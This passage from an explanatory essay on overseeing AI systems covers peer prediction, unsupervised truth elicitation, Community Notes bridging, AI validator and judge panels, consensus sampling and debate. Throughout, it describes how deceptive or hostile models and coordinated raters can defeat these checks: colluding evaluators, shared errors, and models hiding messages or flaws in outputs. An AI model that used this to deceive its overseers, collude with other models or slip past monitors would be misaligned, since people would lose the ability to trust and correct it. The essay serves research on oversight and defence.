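In separate tests, the scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants more reliably when the participants were much larger than the expert. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict an answer without help. A weak one relies more on the other participant's answer, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and receives a lower score.

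The advantage disappears when the expert is strong. Across participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model judging answers directly reached 0.24, so an overseer who has a capable and trustworthy judge should probably use it directly. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

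Most participants in the training experiment were also honest, since only one of the four copies was told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues then varied this number. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant in four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. A weak expert can therefore do more than reward similarity to the majority. However, the deceptive participants did not coordinate their answers, and a group that had agreed on the same false answers would be much better at predicting one another.

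### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may learn to represent whether statements are true as it trains on large amounts of text. Unsupervised elicitation tries to extract this knowledge without telling the model which statements are true. The overseer combines many judgments from a single source, the model, and uses their consistency as a guide.

*Contrast-consistent search* looks for truth in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, credit the method to Burns and colleagues (2022) and describe how it works:

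1. Write each claim in two contradictory versions, such as "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words does not swamp everything else.
3. Search for a *direction*, a weighted sum of the activations, that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.

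The search minimises a *loss*, a number that is large when the scores lack these properties. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of truth that a direction assigns to the two versions, one way to write such a loss is

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but not confident, and give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 are contradictory, and give a loss of 1.45.

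Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so a direction that scores every true claim as false gets the same loss as one that gets every claim right. Canavan and colleagues choose the direction's sign by measuring how often a true statement scores higher than a false one. If this happens 20% of the time, they reverse the direction and get 80%. Their measurement uses the correct labels, so this step is supervised. Outside an experiment, an overseer could choose the sign with a few gold labels, if the direction tracks truth at all.

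### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, gives a set of labels the score

*U* = *a* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where *a* sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, asks the model how probable it is given all the other labelled examples, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose there are 100 labels. If they follow a pattern that the model recognises, it might give each one a probability of 0.9, for a total of 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. If the labels are random, the model can do no better than 0.5 on average, and the total is about −69.

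Labelling every claim "true" would also be highly predictable, so the algorithm counts contradictions as well. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, for example, cannot both be true. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the existing ones.
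3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if they raise the score. Occasionally keep changes that lower it, especially early on, so that the search does not get stuck.

After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

Whether the labels could come out reversed depends on the task. If two different answers to an arithmetic problem are both wrong, reversing the labels would make both true, which is a contradiction, so the contradiction rule helps to settle which way round the labels should go. When the task is to compare two chatbot answers, reversing every "A is better than B" label creates no contradiction. Only the model's existing understanding of words such as "true" and "better", which it learned from human writing, then favours the correct labelling.

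This understanding was good enough in most of the tests by Wen and colleagues. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on the algorithm's labels were as accurate as models trained on gold labels. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right about 80% of the time, the same as with gold labels, compared with 60% for human annotators.

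Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

The method fails when the model does not associate the intended standard with the task. In a test by Wen and colleagues, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentions of the sun with the quality of a poem.

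### Features that are more prominent than truth

Guessing at random is a fairly harmless failure, because a few gold labels would quickly expose it. A method can also fail by finding a consistent pattern other than truth. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods on datasets that contained such a pattern.

In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and changed it in a way unrelated to correctness.

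| Change to one solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The researchers suspect that agreement did the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

Another experiment used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the verdicts of almost every method matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many directions instead of relying on one. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the verdicts of most methods matched general toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. One method avoided this problem with the comments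 but failed on the political statements. It has the model relabel examples repeatedly, using its own earlier labels as a guide. It is related to internal coherence maximisation, which Canavan and colleagues did not test directly, but takes less computation.

Choosing the right sign would not fix these errors, because a direction that tracks political leaning is wrong with either sign. A direction that tracks what people believe may be even harder to rule out. People's beliefs match the truth on every question they answer correctly, so gold labels on those questions would not distinguish belief from truth.

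The methods also work less well when the events to be detected are rare. Canavan and colleagues trained them to spot malicious computer commands using a set of examples in which at least 99% were safe. Only one method ranked malicious commands below safe ones more than 75% of the time. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but it relied on gold labels for simple statements, an easier task. Combining such labels with consistency sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably.

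The researchers could measure the failures in these experiments because they had the correct answers. An overseer who uses such a method because no correct answers exist might see nothing wrong, since the labels would be consistent and the model confident.

### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging selects for agreement between opposing groups of people. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, and Meta has adopted the same approach. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm favors notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree, because under simple majority voting the larger political camp could publish any note it liked.

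Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the core of the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* *f_n*.

- *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i_u* is the rater's leniency.
- *f_u* and *f_n* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political leaning. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side.
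- *i_n*, the note's *intercept*, is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for leniency and shared viewpoints.

This technique is called *matrix factorisation* because it describes a large table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and column. The algorithm chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings. It publishes a note only if the note's intercept is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

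Suppose every rater has a baseline, *μ* + *i_u*, of 0.5, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Eighty raters from the first camp call a note helpful and twenty from the second call it unhelpful. Ignoring the penalties that the real algorithm adds, an intercept of 0 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, so the note stays unpublished despite 80% approval. If twenty raters from each camp call another note helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.5, so it can be published with half as many favourable ratings as the first.

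Flipping the sign of every *f_u* and *f_n* leaves their product unchanged, so the model can't identify which camp is which, but the algorithm doesn't need that information. The sign of the note's intercept is fixed, because the model counts every rater's "helpful" in the note's favour after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint. The anchor is therefore the assumption that agreement between the camps reflects quality.

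That assumption can fail. Bridging may publish a misconception that both camps share, or withhold an accurate note on a divisive subject. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on fact-checking in different languages, mentions the criticism that bridging can neglect contentious but verifiable claims.

The algorithm also penalises large intercepts, so that a handful of enthusiastic ratings is not enough. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that a note with *k* ratings has an intercept of about

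(average remaining helpfulness) × *k*/(*k* + 9).

A note whose ratings average 0.6 after the adjustments needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Many notes never get enough, and X publishes only about one in ten.

### How a minority can suppress notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some of the raters were hostile and coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned towards one side, while rating most notes normally.

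When the other raters were not polarised and chose notes without regard to viewpoint, hostile raters making up about 20% of the total suppressed every helpful note on the side they targeted. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The attack was easier when the other raters were polarised or rated mainly notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, a hostile share of between 5% and 19% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

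A simplified calculation shows why so few hostile raters can block a note. Suppose again that every baseline is 0.5, and that hostile raters are spread evenly across the viewpoints. If a fraction *x* of raters calls a note unhelpful and everyone else calls it helpful, the intercept is 0.5 − *x*. It drops below the 0.40 threshold once *x* exceeds 10%, so the high threshold that keeps bad notes out also makes good ones easier to block.

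To remove unreliable raters, X uses a filter that drops anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In a test with hostile raters who did not coordinate, the filter worked well until they made up about 12% of all raters. Above that share, they changed so many verdicts that their own ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

The simulations probably don't give an exact threshold for X itself, where raters behave in more complicated ways and there are other defences. Even without hostile raters, the algorithm left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished under the baseline conditions.

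### Proposed remedies

Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides and filtering out raters who undervalue published notes. X could also watch for a sudden fall in the number of notes published on one side. It would need an independent way to classify notes by viewpoint, because the algorithm's own estimates can be inaccurate.

Another option is to give reliable raters more influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) replaces *i_n* in the formula with *ρ_u* *i_n*, where *ρ_u* measures how closely a rater's judgments follow the estimated quality of notes after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The existing algorithm in effect sets *ρ_u* to 1 for everyone. As in peer prediction, a rater gains influence by agreeing with what can be inferred from the other ratings. Weighting raters by how predictable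 they are would backfire, because committed partisans are among the most predictable.

Goyal and colleagues require *ρ_u* to be zero or more, because allowing negative values would bring back the mirror symmetry. Their method, like AGORA, can therefore ignore an inverted rater but cannot use the information in that rater's reports.

On 45 million real ratings, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy, measured against each model's own later estimates. When the researchers added simulated attacks by coordinated groups, the scores of targeted notes moved 8–39% less. The attacks still had some effect, partly because the attackers were established raters who had already earned their influence.

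Laprevotte proposes a rule based on precedent, which publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published, on eight measures of support, opposition and participation from the two camps. The note must also pass with one more strongly negative rating added. When Laprevotte added this rule to a reconstruction of X's core algorithm, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But false promotion became easier, as five accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%. The rule's anchor is the platform's record of past decisions, so any notes that manipulators have already got published could serve as precedents for others.

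False promotion also threatens the existing algorithm. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, shows that coordinated accounts can fake agreement between camps. In response, X now calculates a second score using only ratings that it has requested from a sample of contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X does not publish the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts.

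This safeguard can hold back a note attackers have promoted, but it doesn't restore one they have suppressed. It works best against small groups that concentrate on a few notes. If hostile accounts made up 20% of all contributors, they would make up about 20% of a random sample too.

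## Panels of AI models and the problem of shared errors

The thresholds for consensus and robust learning limit how many participants may be hostile. When the participants are AI models, the honest ones can be just as dangerous, because models built in similar ways may make the same mistake. A panel can therefore stay within every limit on hostile members and still approve something false.

### The honest quorum problem

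Suppose an operator asks to give a read-only software account permission to change a company's live systems. Several AI validators check the request against the company's security rules. Each signs its vote, answers on time and sends the same vote to everyone. A quorum approves the request, although the change breaks a rule that keeps critical systems isolated. He and Yu named this the *honest quorum problem* in July 2026, using "honest" to mean only that the validators follow the protocol.

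To account for such cases, He and Yu add two budgets to the usual limit *f* on Byzantine validators. Both count only validators that follow the protocol:

- *e* covers shared wrong approvals. It is the smallest number for which the chance that more than *e* validators approve the same invalid action is at most some chosen δ, such as 5%.
- *u* covers missing support. It limits, in the same way, how many validators fail to approve a valid action because they misjudge it, abstain or answer too late.

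With *N* validators and a quorum of *q* votes, three conditions must hold:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that an invalid action cannot collect enough votes.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid action can still pass.

The condition on conflicting decisions does not involve *e*, because a validator that follows the protocol never signs two conflicting votes, even if its judgment is poor. If *e* and *u* are both zero, the conditions reduce to the familiar *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

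He and Yu illustrate the conditions with seven validators, one of which may be Byzantine. The budgets are invented, not measured.

| Panel | *e* | *u* | Smallest safe quorum | Largest workable quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Seven validators from three model families | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

For the seven copies, the quorum *q* must exceed 1 + 5 = 6, but a valid action is guaranteed only 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 votes, so no quorum works. The mixed panel works with a quorum of exactly five.

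If a flaw makes every copy of a model approve the same invalid action 1% of the time, and the copies can form a quorum by themselves, the system will approve that action at least 1% of the time, no matter how many copies are added.

In practice, *e* is hard to estimate, because measuring how often pairs of validators err together is not enough. Suppose three validators each wrongly approve half of all invalid actions, and the first two err independently. If the third errs exactly when the first two vote alike, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If it errs exactly when they differ, all three are never wrong together. Yet in both cases, any two of the validators err independently of each other.

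The overseer therefore has to test the whole panel on actions whose validity is already known, which requires gold labels. Detecting rare failures requires many labels. If a panel never exceeds its budget in 500 tests, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it does so less than about 0.6% of the time. An attacker who chooses the requests can also look for the rare cases that the tests missed. The researchers He and Yu recommend repeating the tests whenever a model, its instructions or its tools change.

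They also prove that no rule based only on the votes can guarantee a correct decision, so something else has to limit the shared errors or check the action itself. The mirror problem can therefore arise even when no participant is hostile.

### Robust panels of AI judges

Many developers use panels of AI judges to score other models' answers, and usually average the scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, point out that one malfunctioning judge can distort this average. A judge may give nearly everything top marks, or it may produce output that the software cannot read and so records as all zeros. The smallest judge they tested produced unreadable output for 33% of the multilingual prompts in one dataset, although the average across all 13 judges was 3.4% on that dataset and 0.6% on another.

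Each judge supplies a list of scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The RoPoLL method replaces the average of these lists with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

RoPoLL's breakdown point is one half, like that of the medians in distributed learning. When fewer than half the judges are faulty, the error stays within a multiple of the spread of the sound judges' scores, however extreme the faulty scores are. The multiple grows as the faulty share approaches one half.

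Acharya and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by corrupting up to half of the scores from judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters. When the corrupted scores looked plausible for each attribute but not in combination, RoPoLL did about 19% better than averaging. When 30% of the scores were corrupted in this way, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single judge with 675 billion by a factor of 1.31. RoPoLL's largest advantage, up to a factor of a thousand, was against extreme scores. Since a simple range check would reject most of those, the 19% is a better guide to its practical value. Averaging did better when the judges were imprecise but not corrupted.

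The guarantee protects against faults in a minority of judges, but not against an error most of them share. Acharya and colleagues extended their theory to judges whose failures are correlated, and measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 in their own panels. If the errors of 13 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging all 13 reduces random error only about as much as averaging two independent judges.

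*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) tested the geometric median against coordinated attackers. In its system, DecentLLMs, worker models answer a question and evaluator models score every answer on five criteria, each worth up to 20 points. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result.

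In the experiment, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers to one question, and Jo gradually added hostile evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the hostile worker's answer. This matches the design's stated limit of six hostile evaluators out of 15.

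The honest evaluators were still in the majority, eight to seven. The geometric median probably failed because each evaluator's list of scores pulls it with equal strength. The seven hostile lists were identical, so they all pulled in the same direction, while the eight honest lists differed and their pulls partly cancelled out. A breakdown point of one half ensures only that attackers cannot push the result arbitrarily far, which is little protection on a scale that ends at 20.

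An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood the attack. The best answer had seven zeros among its 15 totals, so its median would have been the lowest honest total, 66. The hostile worker's answer had seven totals of 100, so its median would have been the highest honest total, which was only 39. But a single question is little evidence of which median is better in general.

The same table of scores shows a problem that neither median can fix. Six of the eight honest evaluators gave one wrong answer a higher score than one of the correct answers, and the other two scored them equally. The evaluators included models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, so drawing models from several developers did not prevent the mistake.

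### When agreement is evidence of truth

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. He and Yu cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately for the same task could fail together. They also cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling language models about what is true can do no better than asking once, and can amplify misconceptions the models share.

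*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

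Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet. All three further answers repeated the error in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude Sonnet cases.

However, Liu (July 2026) reported in *LLMs as a Jury* that agreement between different models can be an excellent guide for choosing among solutions. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of models from different developers solved the same problem without seeing those solutions or one another's work, and the panel's most common answer determined which of the 12 to select. Liu compared this method with choosing the first model's own most common answer and with using four *trained verifiers*, which are models trained to score solutions.

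| Selection method | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's most common answer | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Best trained verifier on each test | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Panel of different models | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, the panel clearly beat three of the four verifiers, but its small lead over the strongest could be due to chance. The same is true of its lead over the best verifier on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, too few to measure small differences reliably. The panel therefore roughly matched the best trained verifier on each test, and it needed no labelled training data.

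What separates these results from the Colombian ones is partly whether the models fail on the same questions, and partly whether they then give the same wrong answer. Liu's formula for the chance that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer keeps the two apart:

(chance that all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*,

where *s* is the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer.

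The correlation between errors determines the first factor. Liu measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Even across families, errors are far from independent. The table applies the formula to four models that are each right 60% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | All four wrong | Same wrong answer, *s* = 0.3 | Same wrong answer, *s* = 0.9 |
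|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.02% | 1.7% |
| 0.47 | 17.9% | 0.14% | 11.7% |

Agreement is a good sign of a correct answer in competition maths because there are countless ways to get a number wrong, so models that make mistakes tend to give different answers. In Liu's tests, a unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

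A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so wrong verdicts always match and *s* is 1. This applies to a validator that approves or rejects an action, and to a judge that picks the better of two answers. For the four models in the table with a correlation of 0.47, the chance of a unanimous wrong verdict would be 17.9%. Liu's results are therefore a poor guide to how well such panels work, unless the overseer can have the models solve the problem themselves instead of judging someone else's solution.

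Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the best member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Unequal abilities may also have limited the performance of the 15 models in the Colombian test. But an overseer without an answer key often cannot tell which member is best.

None of Liu's models was hostile, but attackers who agree on an answer would benefit from the same scattering. Suppose three honest models are independently right 60% of the time, and two hostile ones give the same wrong answer. The right answer wins outright only if all three honest models give it, and ties if two do. If a coin toss breaks ties, the panel is right about 43% of the time, less often than one honest model.

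Letting the models discuss a question first may make shared errors worse. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another model's view, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 models. In populations of four of the eight models, confidence in some false claims kept rising until the whole population believed them, regardless of who talked to whom. Even a small bias can cause this. If each exchange raises average confidence by half a percentage point, a population that starts at 30% is nearly certain after 140 exchanges. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones may behave differently, but the result supports Liu's choice to keep the panel members apart.

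### Judging safety research

Shared errors are hardest to detect where no answer key exists, as in judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. In each of 92 pairs, the model had to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test uses only labels in which they reported strong confidence.

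The best model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match it 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, the best model's score of 60% is weak evidence that it did better than guessing. A model that guessed would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck is higher when several take the test.

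The human figure shows that the labels themselves are uncertain. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and that the label and a new expert are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.87. About 12 of the 92 labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 87%. If the discussions made the labels more reliable than a single expert, fewer of them are wrong. If experts share misconceptions, more are, and the agreement rate cannot show it. The equation also has a mirror solution, *p* ≈ 0.13, which we reject only because we trust the experts to be right more often than not.

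Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred project would have produced better results. A judge with unusual but sound taste would score badly. Selecting high-confidence labels probably also made the test easier than real decisions, which include close calls.

A panel of judges this weak can tolerate few hostile members. If honest judges are right 60% of the time, they can reliably outvote judges who always choose the wrong answer only when more than 83% of the panel is honest.

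### Consensus sampling

A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that no inspection can reliably detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a defence that uses the probability each of several models gives to an output, without inspecting the output itself. An output that contains a hidden message is much more likely under the model that planted the message than under the others.

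The overseer has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it produce an output, *y*.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to *y*, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Accept *y* with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest divided by the average of all *k*.
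4. If *y* is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose *k* = 5 and *s* = 3. If the models' probabilities for an output are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the three smallest average 0.03 and all five average 0.04, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 75%. If one model's probability is 0.05 and the other four are 0.000001, the two averages are 0.000001 and about 0.01, so the algorithm accepts the output about once in 10,000 times.

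The proof that this limits risk is short. In any round, the chance that step 1 produces a particular *y* is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so the chance that the round returns *y* is

average of the *s* smallest probabilities of *y*.

The chance that a round returns a given output can't exceed the average probability that any *s* models give it, including the *s* safest. Summing this bound over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of a round returning something unsafe is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. With at most *R* rounds, the total risk is at most *R* times that average. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, because the argument works for any set of outputs.

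Adding up the same expression over all outputs, safe and unsafe, gives *Z*, the chance that a round returns anything. *Z* measures how much the models' probabilities overlap. The chance of abstaining is the chance that all *R* rounds fail:

(1 − *Z*)^*R*.

Suppose that *k* = 5, *s* = 3, *R* = 10 and *Z* = 0.3, and that the three safest models have an average risk of one in a million. The risk is then at most 10 in a million, and the algorithm abstains with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Most runs end before the tenth round, and accounting for this lowers the bound to about 3.2 in a million.

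### Why abstaining relaxes the need for a majority

Hostile models can do little to raise the risk. If they give an unsafe output a high probability, the *s* smallest probabilities still average no more than those of the safe models. If they give it a low probability, the algorithm only becomes more likely to reject it. This holds even when *s* is half of *k* or less. For example, if two of five models are safe and *s* = 2, the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of those two.

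However, a hostile majority can stop the system from answering. Three hostile models could give zero probability to everything the two safe ones would produce. The two smallest probabilities for each such output would then be zero, so the algorithm would reject it. With only two hostile models and *s* = 3, this attack fails, because the third-smallest probability is never below the lowest probability from a safe model. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that *Z* is at least a third of the overlap between the three safe models. An overlap of 90% would therefore guarantee the *Z* of 0.3 in the example.

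The mirror argument against a hostile half assumes that the system must answer. If two equal camps support opposite conclusions, any answer is wrong on one of the two readings, but abstaining is safe on both. The overseer still needs an anchor, which here is *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe. If the overseer sets *s* = 3 and only two models are safe, the average may include a model whose every output is unsafe. The average risk could then be a third, which would make the guarantee worthless.

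### Low overlap and other limits

Long outputs make abstention much more likely. Suppose two safe models differ only in style, and each output involves many independent choices between two wordings. One model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for one choice, about 4% for 100 choices and less than one in a billion for 1,000. If a third model is hostile and *s* = 2, an overlap of 4% guarantees only that *Z* is at least about 0.02, so the algorithm might abstain about 80% of the time even with ten rounds.

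Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation because even harmless language models may have very little in common. Overlap is easier to achieve for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. For longer outputs, they suggest training or guiding the models to stay close to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything.

Their image experiment avoided the problem by using the same model for both safe sources. A third source hid a fictitious card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The formula predicts 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which is reasonably close for 30 prompts. The test confirms that the mechanism works when the safe sources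 overlap perfectly, but separately trained models would rarely overlap that closely.

Small leaks can also add up. Kalai and colleagues prove that hostile models can convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when *R* = 10. Each card number in the experiment took 67 bits to encode, so the bound would allow hostile models to leak one across 20 answers.

Consensus sampling also doesn't prevent shared errors. If every model gives the same misconception a high probability, the algorithm will probably accept it. The same is true of unsafe output if a *jailbreak*, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, works on all of them. The method works better against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than *k* − *s* models.

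*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and proposes a version that always answers. If all *R* rounds fail, it returns one of the rejected outputs. This adds a term to the bound on the risk:

(1 − *Z*)^*R* × (chance that the fallback output is unsafe).

The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks quickly as *R* grows. But in the example with *Z* = 0.3 and ten rounds, the fallback would supply about 3% of all answers. If one in a hundred of those were unsafe, the fallback would add a risk of about 28 in 100,000. The risk for the version that abstains is at most one in 100,000.

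## Debate between AI systems before a trusted judge

A panel of AI models that only votes cannot correct a mistake its members share. In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. The judge picks a winner, and one side's reward is the other side's loss. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

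If one of the two debaters is honest, only half are, so methods that rely on an honest majority don't work. Debate can still work because the judge serves as a trusted anchor. The judge can't answer the main question but can correctly settle a small claim within it, and the debaters narrow their dispute until only such a claim is left.

Irving and colleagues first tried the idea on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They called this a basic experiment and said much more research was needed to learn whether debate works with human judges.

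### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose one debater, the *claimant*, reports that 1,024 expenses add up to $50,100, when the true sum is $50,000. The judge has no time to add them up, but the other debater, the *challenger*, has done so. They can settle the matter as follows:

1. The claimant states the running total after half of the entries.
2. If that figure is wrong, the challenger disputes the first half. If it is right, the challenger disputes the second half, which must then contain an error.
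3. They repeat this with the disputed half until only one entry is left.

This takes ten rounds. Suppose they end at entry 613, where the claimant claimed the total was $30,480 before the entry and $30,625 after it. The judge looks up the entry, finds $45, and sees that the new total should be $30,525.

A dishonest claimant can choose where to put the false step but must include one, because its totals start at zero, which is correct, and end at a wrong figure. If the claimant is honest, a dishonest challenger will always end at a correct step, whichever half it disputes in each round. The honest side therefore wins in either role. A calculation with a billion steps would take only about thirty rounds.

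The mirror argument fails here because the judge's check is evidence from outside the debate. Treating the claimant as the honest side would imply that 30,480 + 45 = 30,625, which is false. But the method gives no protection if both debaters are dishonest, since neither would dispute the false total.

In theory, this extends the judge's reach a long way. A judge working alone can check an answer that comes with a short proof. Irving and colleagues showed that two debaters who play perfectly can help the same judge settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. ("Moderate" here means that the amount grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question.)

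Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little the judge needs to read. In their version, the claimant writes down the result of every elementary step, and the challenger points to a wrong one. If there are *s* steps with two inputs each, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify that step, then three more for its inputs and output. For about a million steps, this is 23 bits. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits under any protocol.

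### Refereed delegation of computation

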